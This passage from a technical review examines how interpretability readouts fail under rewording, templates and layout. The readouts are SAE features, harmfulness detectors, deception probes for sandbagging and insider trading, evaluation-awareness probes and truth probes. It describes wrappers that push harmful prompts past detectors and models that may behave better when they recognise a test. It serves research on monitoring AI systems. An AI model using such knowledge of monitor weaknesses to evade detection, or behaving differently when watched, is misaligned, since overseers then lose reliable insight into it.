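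Mei and Ma's results for Gemma show one reason both can be true. Compared with local edits, context and wrappers raised the scores of harmless prompts by about 0.34 and those of harmful prompts by about 0.37. Because these increases are similar, they hardly affect the AUROC, but they push some harmless prompts over a fixed threshold. A separate threshold for wrapped prompts would probably correct some of these errors.

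The amount of movement is a poor guide to the damage. In Llama, irrelevant sentences moved the features about twice as much as punctuation edits did. On average the irrelevant sentences cost the readout none of its safety margin, while the punctuation edits cost it 0.46. The two changed similar shares of decisions, 7.5% and 7.1%. A feature matters to the readout only if it moves and also has weight there, since the score changes by

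$$z(x_v) - z(x_0) = \sum_f w_f\,\tilde\delta_{v,f},$$

where $w_f$ is the feature's weight and $\tilde\delta_{v,f}$ its rescaled change.

Because this is a plain sum, we can undo the change in a few features and see how the decision changes. Suppose a harmful prompt scores 0.4 above the threshold, and a wrapper changes three features, which shifts the score by −0.3, −0.2 and +0.05. The prompt is now 0.05 below the threshold, and the readout misses it. If we restore only the feature responsible for the −0.3 shift, the score rises to 0.25 above the threshold and the readout catches the prompt again.

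Mei and Ma restored the features their score selected, typically about 20 of the 415 or 862 with nonzero weight. This reversed 72% of the errors in both models. Restoring features selected for a different kind of rewrite reversed about 60%, which means much of the benefit isn't specific to one kind of rewrite. But restoring features chosen for being unstable in general had almost no effect.

Restoring a feature helps diagnose the detector's errors but can't fix them in use, because it requires the feature's value on the unmodified prompt, which a detector in use wouldn't have. Mei and Ma also restore features only inside the readout and don't put them back into the language model, so the experiment locates the detector's errors but doesn't show whether the model itself processed the modified prompt incorrectly.

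### When the autoencoder fails and the model does not

An SAE is separate from the model, so a feature can be inactive even when the model still represents the concept. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often features fail to activate on texts that should activate them. For each feature, they collected 15 texts that activate it and asked a language model to write ten more of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. For example, if a feature's original texts all mention watermelons and seven of ten new texts about watermelons activate it, its sensitivity is 0.7.

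They sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Only 2,061 remained after they removed rare features and those that stopped responding to their own examples when the surrounding text was cut away. Most of the remaining features were quite sensitive. But of the 1,347 that were easiest to interpret, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth.

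The new texts could have been bad examples, so Tian and colleagues had human judges compare them blind with the feature's examples. The judges rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from its examples, close to the 83% for texts that had activated it. A label such as "watermelons" can therefore fit every text that activates a feature, even though other texts about watermelons don't activate it.

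Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. The language model was the same, so the difference must come from the SAEs. One likely cause is that narrower features absorb broad ones.

A feature can also appear absent because an unrelated feature's score has risen. Many SAEs are TopK SAEs, which score every feature, keep the $k$ highest scores and set the rest to zero. Suppose $k$ is 3 and four features score 5.0, 4.0, 2.02 and 2.00. After a paraphrase they score 5.1, 3.9, 2.01 and 2.05. The third feature's score has barely changed, but the fourth's is now higher, so the SAE sets the third to zero.

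Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in GPT-2 in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. In one example, a sentence says that the music of the pop group BIGBANG "transcends language". One feature ranked 128th for this sentence in an SAE that keeps the top 128, and its score was only 0.022 above that of the next feature. When a paraphrase replaced "transcends language" with "surpasses language barriers", the feature fell to 155th. This illustrates how crowded the scores are at the cut-off, but the feature may not have been active in the first place. The SAE also zeroes negative scores, and Huang and colleagues warn that features in such examples often had negative scores even before the paraphrase.

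Their statistics count only active features, which they sorted into eight equal groups by distance from the cut-off. After a paraphrase, 94% of the features in the group nearest the cut-off disappeared, compared with 0.6% in the farthest group. About half disappeared overall, so much of an SAE's list of active features can change while the meaning stays the same. They fed the SAE an average over each text's tokens, although it had been trained mainly on single tokens, so the rates may differ in ordinary use.

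Raising $k$ made the problem worse for rare features, those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs. The share that survived a paraphrase fell from 0.645 at $k = 32$ to 0.497 at $k = 128$. Over the same range the SAE reconstructed activations more accurately, so a researcher who judged SAEs by reconstruction accuracy alone would choose the less stable one. The number of features in the SAE made little difference.

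Tian and colleagues, however, found that SAEs with more active features per token were slightly more sensitive. The studies probably disagree because they start from different texts. Tian and colleagues mostly use the texts on which a feature is most active, where its activation is far above any cut-off. Huang and colleagues include every text on which it is active at all, and a larger $k$ adds texts on which it is only weakly active. For example, a feature might be strongly active on ten texts and stay active when each is paraphrased. If a larger $k$ adds ten texts with weak activation and the feature stays active in paraphrases of four of them, its average falls from 1 to 0.7, although it is as reliable as before on the original ten.

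Huang and colleagues also trained an SAE with an extra penalty whenever a feature that was active on a text fell behind competing features on a paraphrase of that text. On new texts, the survival of rare features rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss of accuracy. The training didn't change GPT-2, so at least this part of the instability came from the SAE. The same training helped slightly with a Qwen model and not at all with a Gemma model.

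However, much of the gain in GPT-2 was not specific to the correct paraphrase. The share of active features that stayed active on the correct paraphrase rose by 6.5 percentage points, from 0.690 to 0.755, but the share that stayed active on a paraphrase of a different text also rose, by about 5.5 points. Training an SAE to be invariant can thus make its features more persistent without making them much better at distinguishing meanings.

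Deliberate attacks expose the same weakness, since small, carefully chosen changes to an input can often alter an SAE's features while hardly affecting the model's own activations.

Researchers can usually find out where a failure lies. Suppose a feature for landmarks is active on "The Colosseum is in Rome." but inactive on a paraphrase. If the model can no longer identify the city the Colosseum is in, the feature's inactivity may reflect a real failure of the model. If the model still answers correctly, a refit test with a linear probe can check whether the activations of paraphrased sentences still distinguish landmarks from other things. If they do, researchers can check the feature's score before the cut-off. If the score has hardly changed, competing features have displaced it. If the score has dropped, a narrower feature, perhaps one for Roman buildings, may be active instead, or the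 model may now represent the landmark along a different direction.

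## Testing probes with changes of layout and template

A new layout keeps the sentences of a text and changes what surrounds them, such as the labels in front of a question or the character that separates two examples. Researchers first noticed how much this can matter in models' answers. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) gave models one or five worked examples followed by a question, and varied only the spacing, punctuation, capitals and numbering of the labels. On one task, LLaMA-2-7B answered 4.3% of the questions correctly when the labels read "passage:" and "answer:", and 82.6% without the colons. Most tasks were much less sensitive. The median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points, though the gap reached 76 points in LLaMA-2-13B.

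Later models had the same weakness. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, tried 30 characters as the separator between worked examples. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions.

| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Average of all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% | 33.7% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% | 41.5% | 49.7% |
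| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% | 30.8% | 43.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% | 64.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 33.0% | 69.3% |

Su and colleagues could make any of the models they ranked come first by choosing the separator. But a gap between the best and worst of 30 characters can depend on a single bad one. GPT-4o's worst result, with a question mark as the separator, was more than four standard deviations below its average. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the gaps for the four open-weight models were only 1.8 to 10.5 points. Telling the model which separator to expect helped, and raised Qwen's average on MMLU by 14.2 points. Part of the problem was therefore probably that the models had trouble telling where one example ended and the next began.

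Part of the reported sensitivity to templates comes from how researchers score the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates. When they took the option with the highest probability as the answer, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. When another model judged the written answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) similarly finds that much of the difference in accuracy between wrappers depends on whether a program can extract the answer. Stable averages can still hide changes on individual questions. Human judges in Hua and colleagues' study reached the same verdict across all 12 templates on only 73% of questions.

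*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that asking for an answer in JSON or Markdown made open-weight models reason worse, but had little or no effect on most recent closed models. The best current models may therefore be largely free of this kind of sensitivity to format.

Even a model that gives the same answer in every layout has to represent the layout, at least to continue the text in it. Sclar and colleagues could tell from LLaMA-2-7B's last-layer activation which of ten formats a prompt used, with at least 98% accuracy on every task they analysed. In Mei and Ma's experiments, wrappers also changed SAE features more than small edits did. A probe trained on such activations can therefore pick up a lot of information about layout, whatever concept it is meant to detect.

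### Why a probe learns the layout

Let $c$ be 1 if a text has the concept and $-1$ if it does not, and let $f$ be 1 if the text is laid out like a benchmark and $-1$ if it is laid out like a chat message. Suppose that activations have two numbers and that layout affects them three times as strongly as the concept does:

$$h = (c, 3f).$$

A linear probe with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ gives the score $w_1 c + 3 w_2 f$ and is trained to make this score equal $c$. If $f = c$ in every training text, any weights with $w_1 + 3w_2 = 1$ fit perfectly. The table compares three such probes on a text that has the concept but is laid out like a chat message, so $c = 1$ and $f = -1$.

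| Weights | Length of the weight vector | Score in training when $c = 1$ | Score on the mismatched text |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1/3) | 0.33 | 1 | −1 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | 0.32 | 1 | −0.8 |

The training texts give no reason to prefer the first probe over the others. Training favours small weights, either because researchers penalise large ones or because gradient descent starts near zero. The smallest solution is (0.1, 0.3), which classifies by layout whenever layout and concept disagree. A difference of means has the same flaw, though it doesn't favour small weights. The two averages are (1, 3) and (−1, −3), so the direction is (2, 6), which is parallel to (0.1, 0.3). More generally, if layout is $s$ times as strong as the concept, the mismatched text scores $(1 - s^2)/(1 + s^2)$, which is negative whenever $s > 1$.

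Training on texts that include all four combinations of $c$ and $f$ fixes this. The weights then have to satisfy both $w_1 + 3w_2 = 1$ and $w_1 - 3w_2 = 1$, and the only solution is $(1, 0)$. If the four combinations are equally common, the difference of means also points along the first axis.

A few mismatched texts may not be enough. If a share $p$ of the training texts is mismatched, the difference of means points along $(1, 3(1-2p))$, and a mismatched text gets the right sign only if $p$ is above 4/9. With 10% mismatched texts, the concept predicts the label perfectly and layout predicts it 90% of the time, yet the direction still gives mismatched texts the wrong sign. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports a similar preference in deep networks, which can rely on a feature that is easy to extract over one that predicts the label better. In the two-number model, a least-squares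 fit without a penalty would do better, since a single mismatched text is enough to make its direction (1, 0).

Rescaling the activations does not reliably avoid the problem. Dividing each axis by its standard deviation turns $3f$ into $f$, and the smallest fit becomes (0.5, 0.5), which gives the mismatched text a score of zero. This tie between concept and layout holds only if layout occupies a single axis. If layout occupies nine axes, each as strong as the concept's, the smallest fit puts a weight of 0.1 on each of the ten axes, and the mismatched text again scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

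Whitening also removes the correlations between axes. According to *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), classifiers fitted on whitened synthetic data rely less on a misleading feature. But whitening can't separate layout from concept if the two coincide in every training text. In that case, the mismatched text scores −0.8 with or without whitening.

Real probes can behave like this one. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes to detect deception in Llama-3.1-8B's role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of text. They also restricted the probe to 15 or fewer directions, chosen from the 100 along which the role-play activations varied most. The table gives AUROCs for the two harder tests, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

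| Test texts | Trained on role-play, all directions | Trained on role-play, chosen directions | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading reports | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

The last column is a refit test, which shows that the information was present. The weights in the middle column come entirely from the role-play texts, so its results show that a readout that works in both domains existed and that ordinary training missed it. A failed transfer test therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a shared representation. The ordinary probe relied most on the directions that transferred badly, which Yoo and Skapars describe as encoding surface features of the role-play texts.

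They needed labelled examples from the test domain to choose the directions, which defeats the purpose of a detector for unfamiliar text. Letting a language model choose directions from descriptions of what they encode raised the AUROCs to 0.881 and 0.662 without such examples. The domains also differ in topic and type of lie, so layout is only one possible reason for the failures.

### Crossing layout with purpose

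The same problem is severe for probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers want such probes because a model that recognises a test might behave better during it than in ordinary use. But most tests look like benchmarks and most ordinary use looks like chat, so $f = c$ in nearly all the texts researchers collect.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built a typical probe for Llama-3.3-70B. They asked the model whether it knew it was being evaluated, appended "yes" or "no" as the answer, and used the difference between the mean activations as the probe's direction. This direction separated test prompts from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.816. Prompt length alone gave 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598, so they concluded that the probe detected more than surface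 cues. They also noticed that the prompts it classified as tests often contained more structured or formatted elements.

Viliana Devbunova's *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* tests this suspicion by varying layout and purpose independently. She used exam questions from three benchmarks and ordinary requests from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For the third combination, a language model rewrote suitable requests as benchmark items, for example as questions with four options. For the fourth, a test without a benchmark layout, she took opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark. The table shows the share of each group that a probe in Llama-3.1-8B labelled as evaluation.

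| Texts | Intended label | Probe trained on exam questions and ordinary requests | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, benchmark layout | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines, free-form | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary requests, free-form | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary requests, benchmark layout | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe behaves as the two-number model predicts. It labels both mismatched groups by their layout, so it gets nearly all of them wrong. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the exam questions and the ordinary requests. Formal tone can't explain it either, because the probe hardly ever labelled requests as evaluation when they were rewritten in academic prose without a benchmark layout. Some of the first rewrites contained answers that the rewriting model had added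 by mistake. Removing these raised the error from 55–70% to about 94%, so they had hidden part of the effect.

The 94.5% could also reflect a change in how the model interprets the text, because turning a request into a question with four invented options changes what is asked as well as the layout. A person who didn't know where the question came from would probably take it for an exam question, and the model may do the same. The result shows that the probe's output depends on layout, but it doesn't establish that the output misrepresents the model's interpretation.

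### What crossed training may have learned

Training on all four groups reduced the error from 94.5% to 7.2%, and results at other layers were similar. Devbunova scored this probe on a held-out fifth of the texts. But those texts came from the same four groups, so the test shows only that the probe works on new texts from the groups it was trained on. It could have learned a separate rule for each group, like the probe trained on two formats in the earlier toy example.

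The MuTual lines make this a serious possibility. They are single remarks from everyday conversations, without the questions that turn them into a test. A remark about somebody's weekend contains no sign that the model is being evaluated, so it is labelled as evaluation only because of the dataset it came from. A probe that labels all of these lines as evaluation has learned to recognise MuTual, perhaps by length, since the lines were shorter than the other texts. Both deployment groups come from ShareGPT, so a probe could also succeed by recognising the topics ShareGPT users ask about.

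As a control for the second column of results, researchers could train the same probe on a meaningless division of the four groups, with exam questions and free-form requests on one side and MuTual lines and rewritten requests on the other. No linear probe could learn this division if activations contained only purpose and layout, each on its own axis, but a linear probe could learn any division of the groups if each group also had features of its own. Success on the meaningless labels would therefore suggest that the crossed probe was sorting examples by dataset.

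A stronger test would present both tests and ordinary requests in a third layout that the probe was not trained on, such as emails. As with the landmark test set, the two versions of each ShareGPT request should stay on the same side of the split.

The study's closest thing to a new format is a set of harmful requests from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench. Both probes labelled all of them as deployment. If "evaluation" means that the text comes from a benchmark, the crossed probe got every one wrong. But a real user could equally send a blunt request for something dangerous, so these requests may contain no sign of a test for the model to detect.

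The number of layouts a crossed training set needs depends on the concept. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes for three properties of conversations, using several kinds of conversation for each. About ten examples of a kind gave a probe half of its possible improvement on that kind. Probes trained on one kind and tested on the others had an AUROC of 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for replies that follow the user's instructions. With real conversations instead of generated ones, the figures were 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59.

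For the last concept, a few examples of another kind would help more than a thousand more of the same kind. The kinds differ in subject and in what goes wrong as well as in layout, so researchers can't use the figures to decide how many layouts to include. The figures do show that researchers can estimate beforehand how much a probe needs examples of other kinds, by training it on one kind and testing it on the rest.

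### One concept announced in 36 ways

Rewriting a request as a benchmark item changes the request itself. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, avoids this by keeping the task text byte-for-byte identical and changing only the framing, a short paragraph above the task that describes the situation. Six framings announce an evaluation and six describe ordinary use, and pairing each of the first six with each of the second gives 36 pairs. For each pair, Noël subtracted the mean activation under the ordinary framing from the mean under the evaluation framing, then used this difference as a direction to score 400 prompts from the set used by Nguyen and colleagues.

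The score follows the practice of earlier studies:

$$S = \max_\ell \left|\mathrm{AUROC}_\ell - 0.5\right|.$$

The score uses the layer $\ell$ at which the direction best separates the prompts, and treats an AUROC of 0.3 the same as one of 0.7. A score of 0 means the direction does no better than guessing, and 0.5 means it separates the prompts perfectly.

Researchers had used this score to study whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and reached different conclusions. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that this awareness rises with size across 15 models. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found that AUROC fell from 0.756 to 0.586 as Gemma 2 models grew, and went up and down with size in Qwen 2.5.

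Noël could produce either trend by choosing the framings. The table shows four Qwen2.5 models' scores on three of the 36 pairs. All three pairs use the same evaluation framing, which tells the model that supervisors are watching a monitored trial. The last column shows the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

| Ordinary framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
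| An agent in the middle of a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Over all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative.

With only four models, a correlation can be large by chance, and it doesn't measure how steep the trend is. In the first row, the score rises by less than 0.05 while the model becomes 14 times larger. To check whether the trends were just noise from the choice of prompts, Noël split the 400 prompts in half many times and computed every trend on each half. The trends from the two halves correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after correcting for the smaller samples. So each pair of framings has a fairly stable trend on these four models. Four other models of the same sizes might not follow it, because a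 quirk of the 7B model, for example, would appear in both halves.

Noël repeated the experiment with six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models. Both families again gave a mix of positive and negative correlations, but 67% of the pairs were positive in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2. The sign of the correlation therefore depends less on which pair a researcher picks in OLMo-2 than in Qwen2.5.

### Why more task texts do not help

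The directions depend heavily on the framings. When Noël built two directions from the same pair of framings but different task texts, their cosine was 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, or an angle of about 68°. Both cosines are averages over ten models from four families.

A simple model explains the contrast. Suppose that the activation for task text $i$ under framing $e$ is the sum of a part from the text, a part from the framing and a small remainder:

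$$h_{i,e} = t_i + u_e + \varepsilon_{i,e}.$$

Subtracting the activation for the same text under the ordinary framing $d$ removes $t_i$ and leaves $u_e - u_d$, plus a difference of remainders. A single task text already gave a direction with a cosine of 0.99 to the one from the full set, so the remainders are tiny even before averaging over more texts reduces them. The difference $u_e - u_d$ reflects everything that distinguishes the two paragraphs, including how the model represents being tested, the mentions of supervisors, apps and private chats, and the tone of the writing. The three ordinary framings in the table also include a statement that nobody is grading or reviewing the exchange, so part of the difference may come from that denial.

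Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in the directions to what all pairs have in common, 39.9% to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the ordinary framing. If the directions have equal length, two pairs with no framing in common should have a cosine of about 0.27, and two that share an evaluation framing should have a cosine of about 0.27 + 0.40 = 0.67. Averaging over all combinations of different pairs gives the average cosine of 0.37. Two studies that each wrote their own framings would have none in common, so the cosine between their directions would probably be lower than 0.37.

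The wording also dominated at the last token, where the same comparison gave a cosine of 0.35 across pairs and 0.98 within a pair. Its dominance is therefore not just a result of Noël averaging the activations over all tokens, including those of the framing.

### Dividing up the variance

Even if directions differ, their scores could still rank models in the same order. Noël tested this with generalizability theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists developed for measurements that depend on the examiner's choices. Suppose several examiners mark students' essays. An examiner who is strict with everybody lowers the marks without changing the ranking. But if examiners disagree about which students are good, the ranking depends on who marks the essays, and having the same examiner mark more essays won't fix that.

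A model's score can depend on the pair of framings used to test it, just as a student's essay mark can depend on the examiner. Suppose model A scores 0.30 and model B 0.20 with one pair of framings, and the scores are reversed with a second pair. More scoring prompts would make all four scores more precise but wouldn't settle which model is ahead. Averaged over the two pairs, both models score 0.25, so on this evidence neither is ahead.

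For a study with $k$ pairs of framings and $n$ blocks of prompts, the reliability of the ranking is

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{M}{M + \dfrac{F}{k} + \dfrac{P}{n} + \dfrac{R}{kn}}.$$

Here $M$ is the variance between the models' true averages, $F$ measures how much the effect of framing differs between models, $P$ does the same for prompts, and $R$ is the remaining variance. A value of 1 means a perfectly dependable ranking, and researchers conventionally look for 0.8. The formula leaves out framing effects that raise or lower every model's score equally, because they don't change the ranking.

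With invented variances of 1, 40, 3 and 4, in that order, the formula gives these values:

| Pairs of framings | Blocks of prompts | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.70 |

A hundred times as many prompts achieve almost nothing, because they shrink the 3 and the 4 but leave the 40 untouched.

Noël's estimates for the four Qwen2.5 models are similar. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score, and the framing-by-model term was 13.4 times the prompt-by-model term. With one pair of framings and one block of prompts, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited prompts would raise it only to 0.021. Unlimited framings with the same number of prompts would raise it to 0.541, at which point the number of prompts limits it.

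The 0.8% share comes from four models of one family, and it would be larger among models that differed more. It was 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2, where the framing-by-model term was only 2.1 times the prompt-by-model term. The share also depends on how varied the framings are, and Noël deliberately varied them. The best defence of that choice is that the correlations from both published studies fall within the range the 36 pairs produced.

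Noël's estimates of how many framings a study needs vary accordingly. About nine pairs of framings would bring reliability to 0.8 if models differ as much as published scores imply, and the estimate from the OLMo-2 data is ten. A stricter calculation, which treats the evaluation and ordinary framings as separate choices, gives 56 evaluation framings, whereas studies now usually use one.

Results also depend on details that published descriptions leave out, including which layers count, whether to drop tokens that contain only spaces, and how the prompt file marks the end of a line. Noël tried 12 versions of the procedure that all fit the descriptions, and the choice among them accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single component. At one point in the project, a different line-ending convention changed the tokens and reversed the sign of a main result.

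### What a meaningless direction can score

In the 400 scoring prompts, the test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests, so the two groups also differ in layout and source. Crossed designs are meant to remove this weakness. Noël trained a classifier only on which words each prompt contained, and it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" pointed to a test and words such as "write" to ordinary use. Nguyen and colleagues' checks on length and special characters did not detect these cues. Noël's result shows that anything correlated with layout or source can score well on these prompts. It doesn't show that the word classifier is a better detector than Nguyen and colleagues' probe, because the classifier had the advantage of learning from labelled examples of the same kind.

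Even an arbitrary direction can score well. Noël took the contrasting pairs that Manek had published and reversed the sign of each pair's difference at random before averaging. The resulting direction keeps the style of the original texts but no longer points from ordinary use to evaluation. Such directions still scored far above zero, because the score takes the best layer and ignores the sign. For four Qwen2.5 models, each with two ways of laying out the chat template, they reached between 70% and 116% of the published score. One model was clearly above this baseline with the first template and two others were with the second, but none was with both.

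The trend with model size that Chaudhary and colleagues reported holds up better. Noël estimated how much picking the best of many layers had raised each score, and subtracting that amount lowered the correlation between score and model size only from 0.60 to 0.56. Testing the trend against random directions or other framings would require running all 15 models again.

Newer work still tends to build a direction from a single contrast and test it on classes from different sources. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built their direction from 16 pairs of prompts that tell the model it is talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. The direction separated real user messages from items in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models. Their comparison with random directions makes it unlikely that this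 result is due to chance, but a direction that responds to how benchmark items look would also outperform random directions.

Noël presents the results as a claim about the measurement and leaves open whether models represent being tested. A model could represent being tested clearly and stably and still get an erratic score, because each pair of framings mixes that representation with a different set of other properties. Researchers could reasonably look for the representation in the part that all 36 pairs share. To check whether that part concerns evaluation, they would need to average over many framings and then score the result on prompts in which layout and purpose vary independently.

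## Testing with changed word order and paraphrase

Unlike using a new template, changing the word order or wording alters the sentence that makes the claim. Truth is a convenient concept for testing such changes because a faithful rewrite is true exactly when the original is, and researchers can look up whether the claim is true.

### Truth probes on unfamiliar text

Haller and colleagues trained over 2,000 probes on ten Llama, OLMo and Gemma models. Their simplest dataset, True-False, contains statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". For three others, they joined benchmark questions to right or wrong answers. They then altered the texts in five ways:

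- one to five random character errors
- a stray punctuation mark every 5 to 25 characters
- "Yoda" word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- machine translation into French and Spanish
- negation

Negation serves a different purpose from the rest. It reverses the truth value, so it tests discrimination and not invariance.

New probes were fitted on each altered dataset, which makes this a refit test. The two kinds of probe, one linear and the other a small neural network, read the activations at the statement's last token, at the layer that had worked best on the original text. A third method, P(True), uses no activations. Its prompt contains six worked examples and then asks whether the statement is (A) correct or (B) incorrect, and the method compares the probabilities the model gives the two letters.

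On the original True-False statements, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 in Llama-3.1-8B. The scores fell as the text became less familiar to the model. To measure the decline, Haller and colleagues plotted each dataset's AUROC against its average perplexity, their measure of unfamiliarity, and fitted a straight line. A slope of zero would mean that the methods distinguish true statements from false ones equally well however unfamiliar the text is. The table shows some of the slopes for True-False.

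| Model | Neural-network probe | Linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.17 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | −1.37 | −0.84 | −0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 |

The slopes are a poor way to compare models. The paper calls them standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor is a correlation and can't go below −1. The 70B model's slope on the MMLU exam questions was −5.30, so the slopes must still depend on the scale of the perplexities. Suppose typing errors lower AUROC by 0.1 in two models, but raise perplexity by 50 in the first and by 20 in the second. The second model's slope is then 2.5 times as steep, although its AUROC fell by the same amount. Large models usually predict text better, which may partly explain why the 70B model looks so brittle.

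The linear probe for Gemma-3-4B had a slope of 0.00 (standard error 0.00) on all four datasets. This result is also ambiguous, since either a perfectly robust probe or one that guessed throughout would produce it. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama out of their comparison of model sizes for a similar reason, because its AUROC started at 0.59 and had little room to fall.

Unfamiliarity can't be the only cause of the decline. Translation hardly changed perplexity, yet it lowered AUROC more than its perplexity would predict.

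### Is the representation itself brittle?

Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge is shallow and tied to the wording of their training data. Because they refitted their probes, they can rule out an old readout's failure to transfer, but other explanations remain possible.

The noise may have changed the meaning of some statements. "Scandium has the atomic number of 21" is true, but a single error can turn 21 into 27, making the sentence false even though it is still labeled true. If this happened to 10% of the true statements and none of the false ones, a perfect truth classifier would have an AUROC of 0.95 instead of 1. Haller and colleagues don't report checking that the altered statements kept their meaning. Yoda word order is a better test because it keeps the words, and AUROC fell there too, roughly in line with perplexity. Corrupted characters therefore can't explain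 all of the drops in AUROC, though automatic inversion can also produce sentences that are hard to parse.

The last token may have been a poor place to read the probe's score. In the earlier experiments on typing errors, reading a detector's score some 30 tokens later recovered nearly all of the performance it had lost. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) makes a related objection to truth probes in general. In "Boston is in the US.", the word "US" determines whether the claim is true, but the model may not carry that judgment forward to the full stop. Yoda order also changes which word determines whether the claim is true.

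P(True) partly controls for reading position, because the model answers after a further question and can attend to every word of the statement. It also declined in Llama-3.1-8B, so reading position can't fully explain the results for that model. In the 70B model, however, P(True) declined much less than the probes did. Its slopes on the four datasets ran from −0.37 to −1.36, compared with −1.53 to −5.30 for the neural-network probe. The slopes are comparable because they come from the same model and the same perplexities. The model could apparently still judge many statements that the probes could no longer classify.

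The choice of layers is a likely reason the largest model's representation seemed the most brittle, so that finding may be an artefact. For all but the smallest model, Haller and colleagues tried layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, plus the eighth layer from the end and the last layer. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, so they tested no layers between 28 and the low seventies. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) both picked layer 33 as the best for reading truth in 70B Llama models.

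Finally, the model may have failed to understand the altered sentences. Haller and colleagues repeated the analysis on only those MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B answers correctly. The neural-network probe's slope was steeper on this subset (−0.67) than on the full set (−0.53), so the decline doesn't come from questions the model gets wrong. But the model answered these questions in their original form, so the control doesn't show whether it could still understand them after five typing errors.

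Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train probes to classify statements as true, false or neither, using statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", as examples of "neither". Such probes could test whether typing errors stop a model from recognizing what a statement is about, since a badly misspelled city may be just another unknown name to the model. If typing errors moved statements from "true" to "neither", the probe would be correctly detecting a failure of recognition. A simpler control would keep only the altered statements that the model can repeat in their correct form. If AUROC still fell on those, at the best of all layers and positions, the case for a brittle representation would be much stronger. As it stands, the experiment shows that truth becomes harder to read at one position in damaged or unusual text.

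### Reworded questions

Haller and colleagues left out paraphrase because paraphrases that are both unusual and faithful are hard to generate. Zolfaghari (2026) tested it on a different kind of readout in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*. She fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers, and looked for a direction that separates the two copies' activations. The AUROC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions, but fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 when the questions were reworded with synonyms, restructured, or translated into another language and back.

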